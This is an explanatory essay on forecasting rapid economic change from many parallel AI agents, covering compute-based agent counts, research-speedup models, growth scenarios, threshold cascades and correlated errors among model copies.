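# Why rapid change from many AI systems running at once is hard to forecast, and what forecasting tools can do about it

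## What the argument claims and what forecasters have to work with

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A company that has trained one capable model can run many copies of it at once. The number of copies depends on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Some researchers think that very large numbers of agents working at the same time could change economies and institutions so fast, or in such unfamiliar ways, that the usual forecasting methods would fail.

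Mainstream economists now share part of this worry. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement, since signed by more than 200 economists, which warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time. "We are driving in the fog," said Anton Korinek, one of the organisers (Lichtenberg 2026, *We are driving in the fog*). The statement concerns AI in general and describes what "may" or "could" happen without giving probabilities, so it is better evidence of how unsure economists are than of what will happen.

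### The argument in four steps

1. Developers can copy a capable AI system. A person takes decades to acquire a skill and cannot hand it over whole, while a further copy of a trained model costs only the compute to run it.
2. The copies work in parallel, and on many tasks each works faster than a person.
3. The copies interact with one another and with firms, markets, courts and public offices, and each adjusts to what the others do.
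4. The resulting change may outrun the models, data and procedures that people use to foresee it.

The first two steps are about speed, and the third is about unpredictability. The fourth draws on both, and the two are easy to confuse. Fast change can be predictable. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, and anyone who knows the doubling time can work out its value next December, as long as the doubling time holds. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expects enormous change, but in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) he also describes AI performance as growing "somewhat predictably" with the compute and data that companies put in. Slow change can still surprise people, as the 2008 financial crisis did after years of build-up.

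The first step is little disputed in principle, and the numbers are large. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, to estimate how many processors manufacturers could build. They found that two years' production could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. These are estimates of capacity, and fewer agents may run in practice if data centers are delayed or there isn't enough useful work for them.

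The second step is more open to doubt. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, explain that copies might work together better than people do because they share the same internal parameters and can pass each other their complete working state, while a human colleague passes on a summary that loses detail. Thousands of copies could then explore different branches of a problem and share what they have checked as they go. But they also judge present systems to be fairly poor at coordinating, and offer this as a reason why large gains in capability have so far brought little economic transformation. The futurist Ramez Naam goes further in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), where he doubts that running large numbers of agents in parallel will dramatically increase what AI can do. If Naam is right, the later steps are much weaker, but they still matter because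 a large number of mediocre agents can disrupt a market or a public office.

### When, how large and what kind

A forecast can miss the date of a change, its size, or the kind of change it is. Forecasts of the financial crisis missed all three. In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed the credit crunch coming. The economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy replied the next year, after a forum at the British Academy, that many people had foreseen a crisis but nobody had foreseen its exact form, its timing or its ferocity (Besley and Hennessy 2009, *The Global Financial Crisis*).

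Their explanation bears on the third step of the argument. One large bank reputedly employed 4,000 risk managers, but most risk calculations covered separate parts of financial activity, and each part could look safe while the connections between them grew dangerous. No single authority had jurisdiction over the whole. The economic models of the day were good at predicting small and short-term risks, but few could describe what would happen once things went badly wrong. This supports the claim that interaction makes a system hard to forecast. It doesn't support the claim that AI will make events move faster, since all of this happened at human speed.

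The three misses do different amounts of damage. A government that expects the right kind of change five years too early wastes some money, but it can still use its plan later. Missing the kind of change is worse, because a plan for gradual job losses in call centers won't help if the courts are instead swamped by millions of competently drafted claims. Misses of kind are also the hardest to detect beforehand, because nobody has asked forecasters the relevant question.

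### Good, Vinge and the single machine

The older form of the argument concerned one machine, or a few. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined teaching a sufficiently intelligent machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He wrote that an "explosive development in science" would follow, meaning progress far faster than in any science before. The name that stuck, "intelligence explosion", came three years later. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one.

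This argument is about speed. It has little to do with forecasting, apart from an aside in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where Good (1965) asked of the machines that would come after the first, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good forecast dates badly, guessing 1978 in the 1962 essay and putting the odds at better than even for the twentieth century in the 1965 paper. Good was better at forecasting what kinds of machines would come. The 1962 essay predicts machines that translate languages and write music and poetry. It also predicts machines that exchange information so quickly that they act as one, with an advantage over human committees, which must rely on slow speech. A note to that essay raises the main objection to large groups of agents, that a brain past a certain size might meet problems of organization it could not overcome,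 as businesses and countries can.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that the explosion would limit what people can foresee. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He supports this mostly by analogy. People can solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they run "what if" experiments in their heads, and machines that ran such simulations much faster still would surpass people about as far as people now surpass animals. Vinge adds that science-fiction writers, who extrapolate for a living, had begun to find a point in the future beyond which they could not see.

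Taken literally, the claim is too strong, and Vinge does not keep to it. Later in the paper, he forecasts minds that communicate at very high bandwidth and selves that can be copied and merged, both beyond the point where forecasting is supposed to fail. So some general features may be foreseeable even when the details are not. This weaker claim is also more useful, because it leaves forecasters those general features to predict.

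### From one machine to populations of agents

In recent work, the difficulty comes from how many AI systems there are and how they interact, and it doesn't depend on any machine being cleverer than every human. Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that economists cannot simply relabel the people in their models as AI agents. Training leaves an agent's goals opaque, even to its developer. Evidence on how agents choose is thin and goes out of date with each new generation of models. Small differences between human and AI behavior can also grow large in equilibrium, the state a market reaches once every participant has adjusted to all the others. They think economists will need new methods and theories to predict what such agents do.

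Another part of the argument is statistical. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors don't cancel as well as independent errors do. If 10,000 shoppers each misjudge a product's value by some typical amount, and their errors are independent, the error in their average judgment is only 1% of one shopper's. If the shoppers are instead agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.1, the error in the average is about 32% of a single agent's, and adding more agents hardly helps. Economists can often forecast a crowd's behavior better than any one person's because individual errors cancel, and copying weakens that cancellation.

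If the copies are alike, though, a researcher who tests one learns something about all of them. Hadfield and Koh also point out that laboratory experiments on AI agents are cheaper than experiments on people and can run at larger scale. Such tests reveal more about how an agent behaves on its own than about what happens when agents from several developers interact, which *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) discusses.

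That paper, mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a layer of the economy in which agents transact with one another too fast and at too large a scale for people to oversee directly. Different people and organizations control the agents, so there may be no one who can observe the whole system. Each agent's behavior also changes the conditions the others face, so a forecaster's data from last month may describe a system that no longer exists. If trouble among the agents spread into the ordinary economy, the consequences could be hard to anticipate.

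Both works draw on theory and on simpler systems, chiefly automated trading. Tomašev and colleagues say that trading algorithms are thought to have triggered the best-known case, the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices suddenly collapsed. Hadfield and Koh say only that the algorithms probably made it worse. If the crash began elsewhere, it is weaker evidence that interacting programs produce surprises by themselves. Still, forecasters are better placed in one respect with many machines than with a single mind far beyond human understanding, which nobody has experience of predicting. People have long, if mixed, experience of predicting markets, traffic and epidemics, where the trouble also comes from many parts acting on one another.

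### The data and the tools

Forecasts need measurements to start from, and measures of AI's reach into jobs disagree. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed each occupation is to AI, Lichtenberg reports. Some use records of what workers do with chatbots, and others use judgments of what AI could do in theory. The theoretical measures are systematically higher, and the five disagree most about the jobs that people most often call at risk, such as telemarketer and tax preparer. Averages can also hide change. Erik Brynjolfsson's dashboard of 4.6 million US workers shows employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations shrinking by more than 4% a year while the overall labor market looks calm. Even a single AI company is hard to observe from the inside. Clark describes Anthropic as increasingly like "an ecology filled with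 agents", whose human staff must still work out how to observe it and which behavior counts as normal.

With data of this quality, forecasters use several tools. Trend extrapolation extends a measured rate of change into the future. Economic models use equations to connect inputs such as labor and compute to outputs, so a user can change one assumption and see the effects. Imas and colleagues stress that their model's results are scenarios that follow from its assumptions, not empirical forecasts. Expert surveys collect the judgments of people who know a field. Forecasting tournaments put the same questions to many participants and score their answers. Superforecasters are people with top accuracy records in past tournaments. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents corresponds roughly to a probability of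 30%. A scenario is a detailed, internally consistent story of one possible future, which need not be the most likely one.

### How to judge a probability

An event given a 70% chance will sometimes fail to happen without the forecast being a mistake, so judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about seven in ten of the events given a 70% chance happen. A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day.

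The Brier score rewards both calibration and informative forecasts. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to an event that happens, 20% to one that does not, and 90% to another that does not. The three scores are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.81, which average 0.31. Because of the one confident mistake, this is worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by answering 50% each time. Forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%.

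The score does a poor job of separating good forecasters from bad ones when events are rare. If the true chance of some upheaval is 5%, a forecaster who says 5% will beat one who says 1% by only 0.0016 per question on average. The fivefold difference between their forecasts would matter a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on preparation, but the government would need scores from a very large number of similar questions to tell which forecaster to trust.

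When the answer is a date or a quantity, forecasters can give a credible interval, a range they believe contains the true value with a stated probability. If they are well calibrated, nine in ten of their 90% intervals will contain the true value. Vinge came close to giving a credible interval when he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. But he gave no probability, so his statement cannot be scored exactly, even after 2030. Good gave only a single year, 1978.

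A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome given a stated event or policy. An example is the probability that unemployment passes 8% within two years if Congress taxes the use of AI agents. Policymakers want such forecasts because they choose among policies. But if Congress never passes the tax, nobody can score the forecast. A high probability also doesn't mean that the tax would cause unemployment, since Congress might pass it only after jobs had already begun to disappear.

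## How running many copies of an AI could speed up research and production

The number of copies a company or country can run at once equals its available compute divided by the compute each copy needs. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives rough figures for both in the notes to one of its economic models. It estimates that at the start of 2025 the world could perform about 10²⁸ operations a year for running AI systems. The human brain may do the equivalent of about 3 × 10²² operations a year. If each copy needed as much compute as a brain, the world could have run about 330,000 copies.

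This number only illustrates the method, because nobody knows how much compute a copy would need to replace a skilled worker. Epoch AI assumes 10²⁴ operations a year for the hardest tasks, which lowers the count to 10,000. It considers this compute requirement uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction, so the count could be anywhere from 100 to a million. Li and Bye's far higher estimate is based on the compute that existing models need instead of the brain's.

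### Why the count can grow so fast

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the number of AI copies at a given level of skill could grow about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers worldwide grows by at most 4%. The estimate combines two trends. The compute available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year as companies install more and better chips, and the compute each copy needs falls about tenfold a year as software improves. The paper bases the tenfold figure mainly on prices. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). By early 2025, a model that did better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04 for the same number.

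The price of answering test questions is an unreliable guide to the cost of doing research, and one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's own footnotes implies a slower rate. They reason that halving the cost of running a language model takes about four times as much effective training compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). Effective training compute was growing about tenfold a year. By that rule, the cost of running each copy would fall only about threefold a year, and the number of copies would grow about eightfold.

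Even at the slower rate, the number of AI copies would grow far faster than a human workforce. Starting from 330,000, two years of eightfold annual growth gives 21 million copies, and 25-fold annual growth gives 206 million. A human workforce of 330,000 growing at 4% a year would reach 357,000. At the AI growth rates, even a large error in the starting number shifts the timing by only a year or two. If each copy needs 100 times more compute than expected, 25-fold growth makes up the difference in about 17 months, and eightfold growth in a little over two years.

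### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that growth of this kind could compress a century of technological progress into ten years. People still do most research, so total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. AI's contribution is small but grows much faster. Once AI systems together contribute as much as human researchers do, which they call parity, the total starts to grow at close to AI's rate. They think parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one. They calculate that a century of progress in the decade after parity would take a 600-fold increase in total research effort, or nearly doubling it every year.

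They think this would happen even if AI never sped up work on its own software. In their conservative case, AI reaches parity just as power shortages stop training runs from growing. Compute for running AI still doubles every year, growing about 1,000-fold over the decade. Software still becomes about 2.5 times more efficient every year, or roughly 10,000 times over the decade. Together, these increase AI research effort ten-million-fold, which they estimate is enough for more than three centuries of progress.

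Much of that margin comes from software gains. If AI doesn't speed up the work of producing them, human researchers would have to keep efficiency rising at close to its recent pace for another ten years, with no growth in the compute used for training. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they could. Estimates of how much software improves in return for research effort come from years when compute was growing rapidly, and the same effort would probably achieve less if compute grew slowly. Without any software gains, the growth in compute would still raise research effort 1,000-fold, which is not far above the required 600-fold.

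The case also depends on reaching parity, which is hard to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the link between AI capability and effective research effort as the hardest to measure of the three links it analyzes. In November 2026, Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the group's standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. But the test covered one organization's work, and a model can fall short of a good all-round employee while outdoing people at particular kinds of research.

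### What an extra researcher adds

The 600-fold requirement is so much larger than the tenfold speed-up it is meant to buy because research effort has diminishing returns. Economists often describe these with an idea-production equation, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use a version of it:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

- A is the stock of useful ideas, or the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount that researchers add to it per unit of time.
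- L is the number of researchers. An AI system counts as however many people it could replace.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) shows how much extra researchers add when they all work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the output of ideas. If it is lower, some of them duplicate what others are doing.
- φ (phi) shows how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, past discoveries help. If it is negative, they make the next ones harder to find, because researchers have already used up the easy ones.

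Duplicated work can greatly reduce the gain from adding researchers. With the stock of ideas held fixed, a thousandfold rise in researchers multiplies the output of ideas by 1,000^λ, which is about 32 if λ is 0.5 and about 178 if λ is 0.75. At 0.5, a thousandfold rise in output would take a million times as many researchers. Epoch AI uses a λ of about 0.4, drawn from data on the chess program Stockfish. At that value, a thousandfold rise in researchers multiplies output by only about 16.

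Nobody has a good estimate of λ for AI researchers. It will depend heavily on how often copies try the same idea and on how well they coordinate, which Imas, Koh and Legg model. In a small experiment in *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel reached higher accuracy sooner than one working alone, but they cost $280 in total, compared with $92 for the single laboratory, and could unknowingly run similar experiments.

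The value of φ determines how long a burst of progress lasts. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, δ L^λ A^(φ−1). Suppose φ is 0, λ is 0.5, and the number of researchers rises a thousandfold and then stays constant. Technology at first grows about 32 times faster than before, but once it has advanced 32-fold, its growth rate has fallen back to its original level. If φ is negative, the burst ends sooner. In these cases, a single large batch of copies speeds up progress only temporarily, and sustained fast growth requires the number or quality of copies to keep rising.

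### Work that more copies cannot speed up

In the idea-production equation, enough weak researchers can always make up for a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move, with four world-class players suggesting options. They use the game to argue that smarter models could add even more than their 25-fold figure implies. The game is also a reason not to expect much from millions of copies of a mediocre model.

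Even excellent copies run into bottlenecks. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and the team spends 10 of them waiting for an experiment that can't be shortened. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. If it does that work 100 times faster, the project still takes 10.9 days. The total speed-up stays below tenfold however many copies help. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so no number of copies could achieve it if 10% of the work in every field couldn't be sped up.

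Work that only people can do is a softer limit than waiting time, because people can move to it. When AI takes over 90% of research tasks, the human researchers can crowd into the remaining 10%, which then get ten times as many people each. Tadepalli derives the most that research capacity can rise as a result:

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. If tasks cannot substitute for each other at all, σ is 0, and automating 90% of tasks gives a tenfold ceiling. If σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses to fit the model to data, the ceiling is about 370-fold. The remaining 10% of tasks can therefore be a severe bottleneck or a fairly mild one, depending on σ, which is hard to measure. But extra staff can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients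 for five years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment will slow progress, so they round their requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten, to 10,000-fold. They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology might supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. With so much thinking available, researchers could also design far better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

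The tenfold allowance doesn't answer the objection, because no amount of effort can raise a true ceiling. The point about averages is correct, but it changes what the forecast means. A century of progress in mathematics and software would transform some industries but do little for a patient waiting for a new drug. The point about better experiments is the strongest, because it suggests that the part of research nobody can speed up may be much smaller than it looks today.

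AI could also raise its own ceiling by improving its software, with no extra chips or people. Tadepalli finds that such progress keeps accelerating only if the rates of return for efficiency and capability are both above 1. That means each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both the research that a given amount of compute can do (efficiency) and the ceiling set by tasks that only people can do (capability). The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, but both ranges extend well below 1. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations.

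MacAskill and Moorhouse also put the chance at roughly even. Both figures are near even mostly because so little is known. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten, and Tadepalli calculates that knowing this one rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The calculation also leaves out any shortage of compute for training models and running experiments, which could prevent the acceleration even if both returns were high enough.

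### RAND's two worlds

Copies can contribute to the economy through ordinary production work as well as research. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by RAND, models both effects by comparing two scenarios. In "Tool World", AI only assists people, and makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace people entirely, and each agent does the work of 1 to 10 people in production or 1 to 20 people in research. In the model, the number of agents equals the stock of compute multiplied by a conversion factor, which is equivalent to the division at the start of this section. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, falling compute prices can also make the number of agents grow faster than the stock of compute.

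Sytsma simulated both worlds 1,000 times over the years 2025 to 2045, each time drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. On average, GDP grew by 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World. The headline result of 3.8 percentage points is the gap between those two worlds, not the gain over an economy without AI, which grew by 1.8% a year in the same model.

Sytsma finds that by 2045 Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's. A few runs with explosive growth raise the averages considerably. An economy that grew at Agent World's median rate of 4.6% a year for 20 years would be only about 1.7 times as large as one that grew at 2.0%. The median gap in annual growth is 2.6 percentage points, and in about 2% of runs Agent World ended up slightly poorer than Tool World.

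The conversion factor from compute to agents affects the gap more than any other uncertain number in the model. It is also among the least known, and Sytsma lets it vary a thousandfold. Several other choices favor Agent World. The model assumes that there is no duplication penalty (λ is 1), that agents are perfect substitutes for people, and that the economy adjusts without friction to agents that are safe and do what people want. Sytsma presents the results as an upper bound on the benefits, not a prediction.

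The report also finds that partial adoption brings little benefit. In runs where agents made up at least 90% of researchers, Agent World's annual growth rate was at least 15 percentage points higher than Tool World's by 2045. Where they made up less than 25%, the advantage was small. This is only weak evidence that a country should adopt agents fully, because the runs with the most agents were generally also those where agents happened to be cheap and productive. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a country would gain by raising the share of agents alone.

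### An explosive model and a modest one

Growth is much faster in Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model (2025). In the model, investment pays for compute, which is used to train AI systems that can do more kinds of tasks and to run more AI workers on each kind. Those workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. During automation, the model's world economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year.

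Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With these included, growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

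These results are compatible with the bottleneck argument, even though people must still do most of the work. The default setting in *GATE* for how well tasks substitute for each other is almost the same as Tadepalli's. With 30% of tasks automated, that setting limits effective labor to about 2.5 times its original amount. An economy that reached this limit in five years would grow by about 20% a year over that period, if its capital kept pace. A bottleneck limits how much the economy can gain at each stage of automation, but growth can still be very fast for a few years, and the limit rises as AI takes over more tasks.

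Some of the model's output is plainly wrong. In the default run, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and far more than anyone spent. The same run has the economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They aren't sure why investment in the model is so far from reality, but they suggest that investors may see important things that the model leaves out.

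At the other end, Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the productivity gain is roughly the share of economic activity that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving. For example, if AI affected 5% of the economy and cut costs there by 20%, productivity would rise by about 1%. Even if copies became so cheap that this work cost nothing, the gain would be only about 5%. Acemoglu takes both numbers from existing studies. According to Potlogea and Ho, he expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) is based on the same two factors.

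| Model | What AI does | Does AI speed up research outside AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Cuts the cost of some existing tasks | Not included | Less than 2% added to US GDP over ten years |
| Sytsma, Tool World | Assists human researchers | Yes, through people | GDP growth of 2.0% a year, 2025–2045 |
| Sytsma, Agent World | Replaces workers and researchers | Yes, directly | GDP growth of 5.8% a year, 2025–2045 |
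| *GATE* | Replaces workers, one task after another | No | Growth above 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated |

The largest gap in the table comes from whether an extra copy counts as an extra worker. In Agent World and *GATE* it does, so the labor force can grow as fast as people can build and improve chips and software. In Acemoglu's formula, more copies matter only if they lower the cost of tasks that AI already affects or let it take on new ones. Tool World also keeps AI in a supporting role, where it adds only about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, close to Acemoglu's estimate. Part of the disagreement is about which AI systems to model, since Acemoglu could be right about the tools in those studies and Sytsma about agents that can replace any worker.

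Faster research cannot explain why growth is higher in *GATE* than in Agent World, because *GATE* leaves out all technological progress outside AI. *GATE* also includes bottlenecks between tasks, which Agent World does not. The main reason is probably investment. In *GATE*, an imaginary planner concerned with everyone's long-run consumption can invest a quarter of world output in AI at once, while Sytsma assumes society spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on compute. The two growth rates also measure different things, since one is an average over 20 years and the other is the rate at a particular stage of automation.

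### Conditional results, not dates

None of these models can predict when rapid growth will begin, because the timing depends on their users' inputs. Sytsma takes the start dates for faster agent growth, 2026 to 2030, from published predictions, including one by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. An acceleration soon afterwards in the model's results is therefore not evidence that those predictions were right. In *GATE*, the date depends heavily on how much effective compute it takes to train a system that can do every task. Epoch AI's range for this amount is 10³³ to 10⁴¹ operations. Even if effective training compute kept growing tenfold a year, reaching the top of that range would take eight years longer than reaching the bottom.

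Epoch AI describes the model's outputs as "conditional forecasts", and the description fits the other models too. If AI agents can replace people in a large share of tasks and investors keep paying for compute, the models produce growth well above any on record under a wide range of other assumptions. If AI only makes some existing tasks cheaper, the gain is modest no matter how many copies run. The models also help forecasters decide what to measure, such as the compute needed to replace one worker, the pace of efficiency gains, and the share of tasks that AI can do without help.

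## Why groups of AI agents could change an economy suddenly

Growth models treat AI agents as extra workers or researchers, whose numbers may surge but who don't watch, copy or outwit one another. Real agents might, and four mechanisms could then turn steady improvement into sudden change. First, firms and agents may act only once enough others have acted. Second, copies of one model may all make the same mistake at the same time. Third, people and agents change their behavior in response to forecasts and policies. Fourth, agents may learn to predict people who cannot predict them. The evidence for these mechanisms varies considerably, and all four face the objection that large groups are often easier to predict than their members.

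### Thresholds in a crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

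If somebody with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks the window but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to one. A survey of the crowd's average willingness to riot would miss the difference. Granovetter notes that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

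The general rule is short:

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

Here r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Jumps also occur in less contrived crowds. When thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six as thresholds become more varied, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

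The same arithmetic could apply to firms. Suppose 100 insurers are deciding whether to let AI agents settle claims, and each will do so once a certain number of rivals have used agents to cut their prices. A forecaster could measure the average insurer's reluctance accurately and still not know whether one insurer will switch or all of them. Granovetter lists the adoption of innovations, strikes and migration among the possible applications, but he doesn't test any of them against data in the 1978 paper.

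AI agents may be less inclined than people to follow a crowd. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave language models a test of herding that earlier researchers had run on finance professionals. Each participant has private information and can either act on it or go along with the others. The models acted on their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades, in which participants follow the crowd against their own information, appeared in 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the humans'. This is good evidence against one way that many agents could suddenly move together. It doesn't reduce the risk much in the insurers' case, because a firm that has to match a rival's price must do so however independently its agents decide.

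### When AI-only firms undercut human ones

Imas and colleagues describe a threshold that involves no imitation at all. They separate competence, which is how well an agent does its tasks, from coordination, which is how well it works with others. In their worked example, each worker in a firm of m workers produces

L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1)

- L is the firm's competence.
- φ (phi) sets the gain from dividing up the work. They choose 1.75.
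- y is the workers' average coordination.

Dividing up the work helps a great deal at first, and then the gain levels off. The cost of keeping everybody informed goes on rising with size as long as y is below 1. Output per worker therefore peaks at a best size:

m = φ/(1−y) − 1

With φ at 1.75, the best firm size is 6 workers when y is 0.75, 16.5 when y is 0.9 and 174 when y is 0.99, so later improvements in coordination raise the best size far more than earlier ones. Once y passes 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so there is no best size. Competence does not appear in the formula for the best size, so a model that gets better at coding raises output without making larger firms worthwhile.

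The example has twelve human specialists, six coders and six writers, who produce 13.8 units each in balanced teams of six. Each specialist has a skill of 9 at one task and 1 at the other, while each AI copy has a skill of 4 at both. A copy costs as much to run as the lowest wage a person will accept. Imas and colleagues hold the copies' skills fixed and raise their coordination from 0.80 to 1.04. By the formula, a copy in a firm of the best size produces about 12.2 units when coordination is 0.80 and 13.7 when it is 0.85. Just above 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero, even though each copy's output has risen smoothly and by only about 13%.

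On another path the decline is gradual. Here the copies coordinate well from the start, at 0.96, and their task skills rise from 3 to 3.4. People and AI already work together in one firm, and the firm sheds specialists steadily, from 4.58 to none when skill reaches about 3.30. (The model allows fractions of a worker.)

Which path an industry takes depends on whether a firm that mixes people and AI produces more per worker than a simple blend of all-human and all-AI firms would. If it does, companies mix them and the human share shrinks smoothly. If it produces less, people and AI work in separate firms, and the human firms survive or fail together. Imas and colleagues also show that better AI coordination can move an economy from the first condition to the second. Unemployment would then rise slowly for a while and spike later, so a forecaster who extended the slow rise would be badly wrong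 even with accurate data.

Imas and colleagues say that these results are not forecasts, and there are good reasons to agree. The paths have no dates, and the whole gradual decline happens while the copies' skill rises by 10%. That rise might take a month or several years, so a "gradual" loss of jobs could still be quick. The sudden drop is so sharp partly because all the human teams in the example have the same costs. Real firms have different costs, contracts and legal duties, so they would reach their thresholds at different times. That would spread the losses out, unless each firm that switched to AI cut its prices and pushed the next one over its threshold, as in Granovetter's crowd. The most dramatic result, in which a single giant AI firm takes over a market once coordination passes 1, holds exactly only as the market grows without limit. Regulation, competition and limited capacity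 would also hinder such a takeover.

Today's agents seem to be well short of that point. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Ord that the output of an AI team is proportional to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the team adds only 39% to 60%. They think this understates the value of large teams, which can also finish sooner. The 0.85 comes from an invented economy, so the gap between 0.68 and 0.85 doesn't measure how much time is left. An economy near its tipping point could reorganize after an improvement in coordination "too small to register on any benchmark", and most benchmarks test one agent at a time.

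### Errors that copies share

Suppose that each of n agents makes an error with standard deviation σ, and that the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ (rho). The variance of their average error adds up n variances and n(n−1) covariances and divides by n²:

[nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

Adding agents shrinks only the second term inside the brackets, which is why having 10,000 shopping agents in the earlier example helped so little. The table gives the standard deviation of the average error for groups of different sizes.

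| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 1.00σ |
| 10 | 0.32σ | 0.61σ | 0.85σ |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 0.55σ | 0.84σ |
| 10,000 | 0.01σ | 0.55σ | 0.84σ |

Even an unlimited number of agents is equivalent to only 3.3 independent ones when ρ is 0.3, and 1.4 when ρ is 0.7.

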